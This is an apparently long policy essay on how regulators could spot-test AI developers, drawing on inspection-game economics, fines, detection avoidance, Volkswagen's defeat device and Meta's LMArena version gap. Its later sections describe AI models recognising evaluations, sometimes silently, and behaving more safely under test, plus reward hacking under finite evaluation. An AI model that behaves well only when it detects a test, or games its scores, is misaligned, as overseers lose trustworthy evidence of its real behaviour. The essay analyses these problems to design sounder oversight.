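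An agency without oversight can also test too much. *Optimal Fines for Environmental Noncompliance Under a Decentralized Enforcement Policy* studies an inspection agency that cannot commit and may base its inspections on the overall level of pollution in an area. If the legislature decides whether the agency can measure that level, it should set the largest possible fine, and can forbid inspections based on the level to prevent excessive enforcement. If the agency decides, the legislature should keep the fine moderate to restrain it. For AI, incident reports could serve the same purpose as the area's pollution level, since a rise in break-outs would suggest that some developer has become careless without showing which one.

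Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study commitment where AI companies already have a legal duty to delete data. European and Chinese privacy laws let people demand that companies delete their data, but a model trained on the data keeps traces of it. Machine unlearning removes the traces without retraining the model from scratch, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The company chooses how much to leave behind, measured by ε, which is zero for complete removal. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, and catches the company with probability 1 − e^(−mε). A company that fails pays a fine and has to unlearn properly.

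If the auditor keeps m secret, its best choice in the model is ln(F × ε / T) / ε tests, where T is the cost of one test. With a fine worth 20 tests, this gives:

| Traces left (ε) | Best number of tests | Chance of catching the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% |

It is not worth testing a very careful company, and a few tests are enough to catch a very careless one. Lin and colleagues conclude that an auditor may reasonably test less as deletion requests increase, if the fine is high. More requests make thorough unlearning more costly, so companies do it less thoroughly and become easier to catch.

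An auditor that announces the number of tests beforehand always does better in this model, because it can account for how the company will respond and can at worst announce the number it would have chosen in secret. But the auditor values fine income as well as compliance. If it cares mostly about income, it announces fewer tests and companies unlearn less thoroughly. The reported gain in the auditor's payoff, up to 2,549% over a method that ignores the company's reaction, therefore does not measure reduction in harm. The calibration also rests on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters. The argument for announcing a frequency is sound, but a regulator should judge the result by compliance and treat fine income as a transfer.

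### A challenge from finite populations

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the size of the fine matters even without commitment when the numbers of offenders and inspectors are finite. They simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At each step a citizen meets an inspector, and each then compares results with another member of their own group. If the other member did better, they copy that member with a probability that grows with the difference.

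With infinitely many players, the crime rate would circle around the equilibrium forever, and its average would be the same whatever the fine. In a finite population, chance eventually leads everyone in each group to make the same choice, for example when the last offender stops offending. Since players only copy one another, nobody can bring back a choice that has died out.

Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting and counted how often crime disappeared. Very large fines almost always eliminated it, as did fines only just above the gain from the crime, while fines in between eliminated it least often.

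Both successes depend on inspectors failing to adjust. When the fine is just above the gain, inspectors must inspect nearly all the time to deter anyone, and by chance they tend to all end up inspecting every time. After that they can never stop, so crime dies out. When the fine is very large, the formula that sets the speed of copying makes inspectors slow to react, and offenders give up before inspectors cut back. A regulator that cannot stop testing, or is slow to stop, has in effect committed itself to testing. So for a regulator that can change its plans each year, the simulations support commitment more than large fines.

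They also fit frontier AI only loosely, since it has a handful of developers that plan ahead and, in each jurisdiction, one main regulator. Their simulations with very few inspectors offer a more useful warning. In those, the fine stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is rarer than the equilibrium rate, inspectors find so little that they all stop inspecting, and everyone turns to crime. An AI regulator whose early tests come back clean faces the same temptation to stop testing.

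### Paying inspectors for what they catch

A legislature might try to lower the violation rate by giving inspectors a share of the fine, which raises G. *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky 1979) discusses giving the fine to private parties to encourage them to discover and report harmful acts such as air pollution and antitrust violations. In the inspection game, if the agency keeps a tenth of a $2 billion fine, G rises from $500 million to $700 million, and the share of developers that skip the work falls from 5% to 3.6%.

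Spot testing fails when developers can see how hard inspectors are trying before they decide what to do. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators licensed by the government. Each regulator chooses whether to pay for good testing tools, and companies then choose whether to be careful. Some companies are careful only when their regulator has good tools.

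Suppose good tools cost $10 million a year and the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Once a regulator buys the tools, the companies it supervises operate safely, so it earns no bounties and loses $10 million a year, while a regulator without tools loses nothing. In the long run, regulators stop buying tools and companies stop being careful. A larger bounty does not help, because a regulator that deters everyone never collects it.

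Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator a fixed sum and take it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. A regulator with good tools keeps the payment because companies behave, while one without them loses it. If the tools cost $10 million and a regulator without them never catches anything, any payment above $10 million makes them worth buying. Bova and colleagues warn that too generous a payment would lead regulators to slow companies down even when the risks were low.

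The scheme needs someone else to discover what the regulator missed. In the model, the government learns of every miss. If it learns of only one in five, the payment has to exceed $50 million to have the same effect. For AI models, misses would most likely be discovered through incidents, university researchers, former employees and a second team of testers, all of which catch only some of them. The government could also include systems it knows are flawed among those it sends for testing, and withdraw the payment from testers who pass them. This would make misses much easier to discover, because the government would already know the right answer.

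### What developers learn from silence

Developers do not usually know how often tests take place and have to infer it from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that is unsure whether its inspector is constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector has a fixed, low chance of auditing in each period. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and audits more often than a constrained one in either case. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

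The effect can be fast. In one of Lukyanov's examples, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a functioning inspector working at full effort audits 80% of the time. The firm initially considers the two equally likely, so it expects an audit with probability 0.41. A firm that cared only about the current period would comply if this probability were at least 0.22.

| What the firm has seen | Its belief that the inspector is constrained | Audit probability it expects |
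|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.41 |
| One period without an audit | 83% | 0.15 |
| Two periods without an audit | 96% | 0.05 |
| Two periods without an audit, then a clean audit | 38% | 0.51 |

This firm breaks the rules after a single period without an audit, even if the inspector is functioning and trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, because more effort by the inspector does not help until the firm sees an audit. An audit that finds nothing reverses most of the damage at once.

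In the model, a detected violation ends the firm's business, so a firm that cares about the future has more to lose. Lukyanov proves that enough quiet periods still lead such a firm to break the rules. His proof needs 61 quiet periods if the firm values the next period half as much as the present one, and 575 if it values the next period at 90% of the present one. These are upper limits, and the firm may start breaking the rules much earlier, but the proof gives no practical estimate for a patient developer.

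A regulator should publish a record of each test, even when the test found nothing. This is especially important for tests run through an ordinary customer account, which the developer may never notice. If the regulator published only its fines, developers could not tell whether it had tested and found no flaws or had not tested at all.

A dependable minimum audit rate is also better than a high maximum. Suppose the constrained inspector in the example could audit 10% of the time and the functioning one only 72%. The expected probability of an audit would still be 0.41 at the start, but after one period without an audit it would be 0.25, still enough to deter. For an AI regulator, this might mean a small permanent testing team with its own computers instead of a large programme that depends on yearly budget negotiations.

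### Testing past violators more

With a limited budget, the regulator can test some developers more than others. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms mostly complied with pollution rules although inspectors rarely came and fines were small. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model, in which firms move between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether inspectors have found them complying. The hope of returning to the lenient group gives firms in the strict group an extra reason to comply.

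Under the EU's 3% limit, a developer with a turnover of $15 billion can be fined at most $450 million. Even with a test every year, its expected fine is $180 million, less than the $200 million saving, so ordinary testing never deters it. The regulator could instead divide developers into a lenient group, tested one year in four, and a strict group, tested every year. A developer that fails a test in the lenient group moves to the strict group, where each test it passes gives it a one-in-eight chance of returning.

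If the developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's, returning to the lenient group is worth about $510 million to it. Skipping the work in the strict group would gain it $20 million now but cost it about $23 million by lowering its chance of returning. So it does the work throughout its stay in the strict group, which lasts eight years on average. The developer therefore complies in roughly eight years out of 18, with an average of 0.58 tests a year, whereas it would never comply under uniform testing every year.

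In the other ten years the developer skips the work. Returning to the lenient group is valuable only because the developer can break the rules there at little risk. That is a poor reward when the flaws could do catastrophic harm. A regulator could offer a different reward, such as approving new releases faster for developers that pass their tests than for those that have failed.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result depends on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and an AI regulator can count on neither. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme in a laboratory, participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, offer another explanation of what Harrington saw, which is that the agency tolerates violations in some settings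 in exchange for better compliance in others. An AI regulator might similarly overlook late paperwork from a developer that fixes dangerous flaws quickly, although outsiders would find such bargains hard to check.

A regulator without any test history has to choose by size, cost or danger. The 2004 paper *Optimal Enforcement Policy and Firms’ Emissions and Compliance with Environmental Taxes* finds that an agency trying to minimise emissions should spend mostly on the firms that are easiest to monitor and gain least from polluting. Garvie and Keeler find that firms with higher costs of cutting pollution usually receive more of the regulator's resources. These findings can both hold, depending on the regulator's budget. Under the 3% ceiling, and with a saving of $200 million, a developer with a turnover of $70 billion needs 0.24 tests a year to be deterred, and one with $20 billion needs 0.83.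 A regulator that can afford to deter both should test the smaller one more often. If it can pay for only one test a year, it can deter four of the larger developers or one of the smaller. It should then test the smaller one first only if a flaw there would do more than about three and a half times as much harm as one at a larger developer.

### Telling developers who is on the list

Announcing the overall test frequency helps the regulator commit to it. Whether the regulator should also announce which developers it will test depends on the budget.

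Suppose there are 20 developers, each with a turnover of $40 billion and therefore a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. Each needs a test frequency of five in twelve. The regulator can run five tests a year.

| Policy | Chance of a test for each developer | Developers that do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 20 in secret | 0.25 | 0 |
| Publish a list of 12 and draw from those | 0.42 for the 12, zero for the rest | 12 |
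| Draw from all 20 in secret, with a fine of $2 billion | 0.25 | 20 |

Spreading the five tests over all 20 deters none of them, because the expected fine is only $120 million. Publishing a list of 12 and testing only those on it deters all 12. If the fine could be $2 billion, five tests would deter all 20 without a list, and publishing one would only remove the deterrent for the other eight.

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, concludes that police should keep their locations on a road secret when they are plentiful, or when the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, so that drivers obey the law everywhere. When police are scarce and the fine is low, announcing where they are at least slows traffic there. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), applies the same reasoning to school exams, where pupils who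 find learning hard do better if they know exactly what the exam will cover.

A regulator faces the same choice about what an AI test covers. If it can test thoroughly for only one kind of flaw, it may do more good by announcing that this year's tests will check whether models help with biological weapons than by testing a little of everything. Developers would neglect the flaws it didn't announce, so it should choose the one with the worst consequences.

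Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) use similar logic to explain police crackdowns, which are short periods of heavy, publicised policing aimed at groups no more likely to offend than others. They show that random crackdowns can be the best use of a limited force, and Belgian traffic data support their predictions. For AI, the regulator could draw a new list at random each year. A developer that leaves a flaw in place while off the list may still have it when listed again, so even unlisted developers have some reason to take care. But if the regulator can rank models by danger, it should list the most dangerous ones instead of drawing at random.

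### Telling a developer when the test will come

A developer that knows the test date can prepare for it. Suppose a developer can hide a flaw by running extra filters for $5 million a week, which cuts the test's sensitivity from 0.4 to 0.1, but the filters annoy customers too much to keep. At the $1.2 billion ceiling and a frequency of 0.42 tests a year, hiding the flaw cuts the expected annual fine from about $200 million to about $50 million. With a week's notice, the developer would hide the flaw, because doing so costs only about $2 million a year on average. Without notice, it would have to run the filters all year for $260 million, which is more than the $150 million it would save.

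Notice also changes the best size of the fine. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, start from a 1990 result by Arun Malik. If offenders can spend money on hiding, a larger fine makes them hide more, which wastes resources, so the best fine may be below the maximum. Eric Langlais added in 2008 that hiding may also become less useful when the authority monitors less, so the maximum fine can still be best. Dechenaux and Samuel find that the best fine is always the maximum when inspections are a surprise, but may be lower when the regulator announces them.

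The European Commission's deepest tests come with notice and its surprise tests are shallow, so the two work best together. The Commission could compare a model's answers during an announced evaluation with the answers it gives through ordinary accounts in the months before and after. A clear difference would be evidence that the model behaves differently when its provider knows it is being tested.

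A regulator can also choose between a fixed calendar and random dates. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz compared the two in a 2020 paper on monitoring a firm whose quality changes over time. Inspections give the regulator information about quality and give the firm a reason to keep it high. If the regulator mainly wants information, periodic reviews are best, because a new inspection soon after the last one would reveal little. If it mainly wants to give the firm an incentive, random inspections, equally likely at every moment, are best, because a firm that has just passed can't relax.

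Spot tests are mainly meant to influence developers' incentives, which is a reason to choose the dates at random. To test each developer in about one year out of four, the regulator could give each one a 2.4% chance of being tested every month. The regulator also has reason to test each major new model at release, when it knows least about the system. Developers would expect those tests, so the random ones should continue between releases.

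### What happened when inspectors came more often

The models predict that more inspections improve behaviour if the inspections find real violations and the violator then loses something. Studies from other fields broadly fit this prediction.

In an experiment published in 2007, Benjamin Olken studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Before construction began, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the roads should have cost. The share of spending that could not be accounted for fell by eight percentage points, from about 28%. Advance notice did little harm because a road with too little stone is hard to disguise on the day of the audit.

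About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors mostly found procedural faults, which were hard to punish, and some officials switched to giving jobs to relatives. Even testing every time does not deter fully if the test often misses harms or the penalty is weak.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen set of factories. They reported in 2018 that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been choosing its targets well. It visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits, assigned at random, found fewer extreme polluters, the only plants likely to face serious penalties. The economists estimated that a visit chosen by the regulator cut pollution three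 times as much as a random one.

The Gujarat result should concern a regulator that can fine only in extreme cases. The AI Act does not list a bad test result as a ground for a fine, so doubling the number of evaluations might change little for a developer whose model has an ordinary but dangerous flaw. The result is a weaker argument against random selection in AI, because Gujarat's inspectors knew which factories were likely to be dirty, while an AI regulator with no test history has much less information about which developers to test.

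Random safety inspections reduced injuries at workplaces in dangerous industries in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from about 2% to 18%. Inspectors chose at random only among workplaces already known to be dangerous, and they could order employers to fix the ordinary hazards they found. An AI regulator could combine targeting with surprise in the same way, by choosing at random among the models that score highest on dangerous abilities.

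In Kjetil Telle's experiment with Norway's environmental regulator, published in 2013, firms complied better after an inspection, but telling firms that inspections would become more frequent had no clear effect. This weakens the case for relying only on announcing how often inspections will happen, and fits Lukyanov's point that firms learn about an inspector mainly from the inspections it carries out.

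Firms also learn from what happens to others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine for water pollution in an American state reduced the state's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant. Most of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, so studying only the fined plant would miss much of it. Because there are so few frontier developers and they all follow the same news, the Commission's first fine could similarly deter the others, though no one has measured this for AI.

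Other evidence concerns what people do when they know nobody is watching. In Washington, DC, public schools, observers visit classrooms without notice to evaluate teachers. The 2024 paper *Does Monitoring Change Teacher Pedagogy and Student Outcomes?* finds that teachers gave more individual attention and emphasized higher-level learning more as monitoring intensified. In periods without monitoring, their pupils had lower test scores and more suspensions.

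Eric Zou found the same pattern in American air pollution, in a study published in 2021. Many official monitors measured particles only once every six days, on a public schedule. Satellite images, which also covered the other days, showed that the air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. The gap was widest where a city was close to breaking the federal limit, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. Continuous automatic monitoring, which China has installed at many sites, closes this gap. Sampling on random days would also close it, with the same number of measurements. A regulator that tests AI models only at release would likewise be letting developers know in advance when tests will happen.

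## When developers or models behave differently under test

Like the air-quality readings in Zou's study, a test result can be accurate for the day of the test but misleading about the rest of the year. Even a regulator's careful estimate of s from planted flaws holds only if developers and their models behave in a real test as they did in the trial.

### Paying to lower the chance of detection

Avoidance is money or effort a violator spends to make detection less likely without removing the harm. An AI developer might pay lawyers to slow an investigation, tell staff not to write down what they know about a flaw, or supervise its system more closely during a test.

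Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added avoidance to the theory of fines. A rational violator spends on avoidance until the last dollar lowers the expected fine by one dollar. A larger fine makes each reduction in the probability of being fined, p, worth more, so the violator spends more on avoidance and p falls.

Suppose the developer in the running example can cut p from 0.10 to 0.10 × 50 / (50 + x) by spending x million dollars. The formula is invented, but it makes each further reduction cost more, which is plausible. The first $50 million halves p, and halving it again takes another $100 million.

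| Fine | Spending on avoidance | Detection probability | Expected fine | Total cost of skipping the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0 | 0.10 | $50 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $50 million | 0.05 | $100 million | $150 million |
| $3.125 billion | $75 million | 0.04 | $125 million | $200 million |
| $8 billion | $150 million | 0.025 | $200 million | $350 million |

Without avoidance, a $2 billion fine was just enough to deter a developer from skipping the work. With avoidance, the developer skips it at that fine, because doing so costs $150 million in total and saves $200 million. The smallest fine that deters rises to about $3.1 billion. If the ceiling holds the fine at $1.2 billion, the regulator has to test in about two years out of three, up from five out of twelve.

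A higher fine still deters more, as Sanchirico explains in a footnote in *Detection Avoidance* (2006). The violator has already chosen the amount of avoidance that minimizes its total cost, so a small change in avoidance leaves that total the same, and an extra dollar of fine adds p dollars to the cost of violating. But p shrinks as the fine rises. In the table, an extra dollar of fine adds ten cents to that cost when the fine is $500 million and only two and a half cents when it is $8 billion.

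Malik's argument that the best fine may be below the maximum applies only if the fine fails to deter some developers, because developers that comply spend nothing on avoidance. A developer that saves $700 million by skipping the work will skip it in every row of the table, and when the fine rises from $2 billion to $8 billion, it spends another $100 million on hiding. That money makes nobody safer, and Sanchirico counts it as a cost to society, like the inspectors' salaries.

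Raising all fines together can also push such a developer towards a worse violation. Suppose the fine for the worse of two violations is always $500 million higher than the fine for the milder one. With fines of $500 million and $1 billion, choosing the worse violation costs the developer another $41 million. With fines of $3.1 billion and $3.6 billion, it costs only another $19 million, because the developer hides its violations so well when fines are that high. A developer that would save an extra $30 million by committing the worse violation therefore prefers it only under the higher fines.

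Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) find the same thing in a paper on price-fixing cartels. A general increase in fines can lead to a more serious offence, while fines that rise more steeply with the seriousness of the offence have the intended effect. In their model, a general increase has this perverse result only where cartel members can report the others in return for a smaller fine. A single developer has no accomplices to keep quiet, so the result applies to it only loosely. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that harsher punishment or more enforcement can even increase the amount of crime.

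In Langlais's *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2006), tougher policies can produce fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes. A regulator could easily misread a year with fewer failed tests in the same way, since the drop may mean that developers have become more careful or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

Sanchirico doubts that punishing avoidance works well, because violators then hide the avoidance too. His example is the rapper Lil' Kim, who lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then lied to the jury trying her for that lie. He prefers to design investigations so that avoidance is harder or less useful. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, similarly find that where avoidance can be regulated in advance, for example by taxing it, doing so reduces the incentive to engage in it. The EU rule on switching off logs during an evaluation is a measure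 of this kind, because it applies without proof that the developer meant to read the questions.

### Changing the violation after each case

A developer that the regulator has caught can also alter the violation just enough that the regulator has to find it again. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model this as a game. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to do harm. If the regulator catches and fines it, the firm decides whether to pay for a redesign that needs detecting all over again. Because fines are limited, the game has three equilibria:

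- full compliance
- harm until recognition, in which the firm violates until the regulator catches it and then stops
- persistent redesign, in which the firm returns with a new version after every case.

In a simplified case with invented numbers, the regulator's speed decides among them. A developer earns $10 million a month from a harmful feature, pays a $30 million fine each time the regulator recognises it, and can redesign it immediately for $20 million. The developer introduces the feature if the first version will earn more than the fine before the regulator recognises it, and redesigns it if the next version will earn more than the $50 million cost of the redesign and another fine.

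| Average time to recognise a version | Earnings per version | What the developer does | Cases for the regulator | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $120 million | Redesigns every time | 1 a year | All year, every year |
| 6 months | $60 million | Redesigns every time | 2 a year | All year, every year |
| 4 months | $40 million | Stops after the first case | 1 in total | 4 months in total |
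| 3 months | $30 million | Complies | None | None |

If the regulator cuts its time from twelve months to six, it has twice as many cases and prevents no harm. It prevents harm only when it takes less than five months. Jin and colleagues call the result when the regulator is slower than that congestion, and they find that the regulator must be faster to avoid it if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply. In the example, if a redesign costs $5 million instead of $20 million, the developer keeps redesigning unless the regulator recognises each version within three and a half months.

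A regulator that cannot work faster could raise the fine for repeat violations. If the second and later fines were $60 million, a redesign would be profitable only if the regulator took more than eight months to recognize the new version, so a regulator that needs six months would have only one case to handle. The law would have to treat the new version as a repeat of the old violation, which the developer will dispute.

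False positives make congestion worse when people have to review what a machine flags. Suppose the staff can review 100 cases a month and 40 products break the rule. One screening tool finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 70 others, so the staff review all 100 flags and catch 30. A more sensitive tool finds 38 and wrongly flags 342. The staff can review only 100 of these 380 flags, and if they choose at random they catch about ten. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection when review capacity is the bottleneck. An AI regulator that uses models to grade millions of answers will probably face that bottleneck.

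*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies a similar framework to competition law. It separates detection from recognition, which is an agency's ability to learn what a new form of misconduct looks like. It concludes that frustration with case-by-case enforcement should not automatically justify broad rules in advance, provided that agencies adapt faster. The case for waiting is weaker for dangerous AI models, because the harm persists through each redesign while the agency learns.

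### Working on what the test covers

A developer that hides nothing can still respond to a test by neglecting whatever the test leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard analysis in 1991. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with weak rewards or a fixed wage. For example, a teacher paid according to test scores in basic skills spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

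Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to an AI agent that developers train with a scoring system. The agent has a fixed amount of effort and always gives too little of it to untested qualities. It gives each tested quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and each untested quality a weight of (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the scoring system, and λ is the degree to which the scores drive behaviour.

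The same equations can describe a developer overseen by a regulator. Suppose the developer has $100 million for safety work on two equally important flaws, λ is one half, and safety grows with the square root of spending, so each extra dollar adds less safety than the last.

| Weight of the test (r) | Spending on the tested flaw | Spending on the untested flaw | Total safety, compared with the best split |
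|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
| 1 | $80 million | $20 million | 95% |
| 3 | $94 million | $6 million | 86% |

Raising the stakes of the test improves the result on the tested flaw but makes the system less safe overall. This conclusion assumes that the budget is fixed and that work on one flaw does nothing for the other. If the threat of a fine persuades the developer to spend $250 million in total, the untested flaw in the middle row gets $50 million again, and the system is no less safe than before. Training a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request may also help with another.

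Wang and Huang also argue that the share of qualities a test can cover shrinks as agents gain tools, because the tools interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, an agent with 10 tools needs 55 checks and one with 50 tools needs 1,275. Unless evaluation budgets grow at the same pace, coverage falls towards zero. The result is theoretical, not based on data, and it treats each pair as a separate quality, although many pairs hardly matter in practice. Still, a regulator that tests agents will have to choose a few of many combinations, and if it always chooses the same ones, developers will learn which.

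### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example of a product that behaved well only in tests. From 2008 the company sold them in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only then. Every model had to pass that test before sale, so the test frequency was effectively one, but the test's sensitivity to this flaw was zero, so it had no chance of catching it. American law already allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the first official notice, but these did not deter Volkswagen because the chance of having to pay them was almost zero.

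Researchers caught Volkswagen by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be cleaner than those sold in Europe because American limits were stricter, and it paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three of them on the road. Engineers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them in ordinary traffic, one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in tests at California's own laboratory.

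After the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company faced questions for more than a year, but according to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it admitted the truth in September 2015 only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

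Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mainly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and accepted $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Steven Barrett and colleagues had estimated in 2015 that the excess American emissions would cause about 59 early deaths and cost society about $450 million. The $4.3 billion is between nine and ten times that figure, so it would be the right fine under the harm rule if the chance of exposure had been about one in ten. People inside the company presumably thought the chance was much lower.

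Regulators changed the tests more than the fines. Within days of announcing the case, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions drivers might meet in normal use, and one of its officials said the companies did not need to know what the tests were. The EU, which had been preparing a road test before the scandal, has required one for new models since September 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. An EU regulation in force since 2020 lets the Commission run its own tests and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also requires each member state to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, whereas the AI Act sets no minimum test frequency.

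### The tested version and the released version

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score that put it second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A note in the announcement said that the version on the site was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which was different from the version the public could download. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from model providers, and it changed its rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

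Unlike Volkswagen, Meta disclosed the difference, and the score measured popularity rather than safety. But the case shows how much a score can depend on which version is tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score among them would have been about two standard errors above their true level by luck alone.

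A regulator that approves a system based on a test needs to know that customers get the same system. This is easiest to check when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can compare the files. If the service runs on the developer's own computers, outsiders see only its answers, and the developer can change the model, its instructions or its filters at any time. Developers make most changes for ordinary commercial reasons, and some make the service safer. But each change makes the test result a less reliable guide to the current service, so a developer should have to tell the regulator when it replaces a version that passed.

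### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also behave differently under test without anybody having planned it, through evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models, when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, do so well above chance.

Developers usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, and the rates vary widely. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced them, reports rates below 5% under every condition for 11 of 15 more recent models. The average was 2.7% when the cue under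 study came in the user's message and 0.9% when it came through a tool. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized".

This matters to a regulator because counts of stated awareness miss models that recognize a test without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very low rates of stated awareness in its own tests, but it says that models are probably sometimes aware without revealing it. The published percentages are therefore best read as lower limits on awareness.

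How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less certain. The same work cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that stated awareness often goes with safer behaviour across models. It also cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers. Because the effects differ, a regulator cannot apply a standard correction to its test results.

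The effect on sensitivity depends on whether a model recognises tests at random or recognises the same scenarios every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 6.3% rate of attacks in AISI's simulation, for which about 46 runs were enough. If a model with the same underlying rate recognises a random half of its tests and behaves well in those, the visible rate falls to about 3.2%, and 94 runs are needed. If it recognises the same scenarios every time, the regulator has another blind spot, because repeating those scenarios won't reveal the attacks.

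Researchers can measure this blind spot as they do others, by planting the behaviour. One team trained a model to add type hints (notes in program code about what kind of data a variable holds) only when it took a conversation to be a test. The hints are harmless, and they show when the model has recognised a test even if its reasoning never mentions one. Other researchers can then check whether their methods for detecting test awareness work on this model.

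A model's awareness that it is being tested can leave the regulator with no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Spot-test regimes need a rule for such inconclusive tests. Counting them as passes would give the most test-aware models the lightest treatment, while counting them as failures would mean fining developers whose models may be safe. A sensible middle course is to run a second test with a different set-up and charge the developer part of the cost, which gives it a reason to make its models testable.

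It would be a mistake to limit how often models can say they are being tested and fine developers whose models exceed the limit. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, these statements are a measured quality, and recognizing a test silently is an unmeasured one. The fines could remove the statements without removing the recognition, and regulators would then lose one of their few signs that a model recognizes a test.

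Responsibility is also harder to assign than it was with Volkswagen, whose staff put the software in the cars on purpose. A model may learn what tests look like from its training data without anyone intending it, and that would not by itself meet the AI Act's condition of intent or negligence. A developer would be in a weaker position if it saw signs that the model behaved differently in tests than in real use and released it without investigating.

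### Designing tests that are hard to prepare for

A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticizes AI rules for focusing on how systems are built and how they perform on tests rather than on how they behave in the real world. The road test addressed the same complaint about cars. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare the model a developer submits with the service its customers reach through ordinary accounts, as suggested earlier. Suppose the regulator puts the same 300 dangerous questions to both, and the submitted version answers 3 while the public version answers 15. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The gap would give the regulator grounds to ask for an explanation, though it would not prove bad faith.

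Testing through accounts still uses invented questions, which a model may recognise as tests. Some tests can instead start from real conversations with identifying details removed, as OpenAI has tried on its own models. An outside regulator would need the developer's data for this and the legal right to use it. People rarely ask for help with a weapon, so the regulator would have to write most of those conversations itself.

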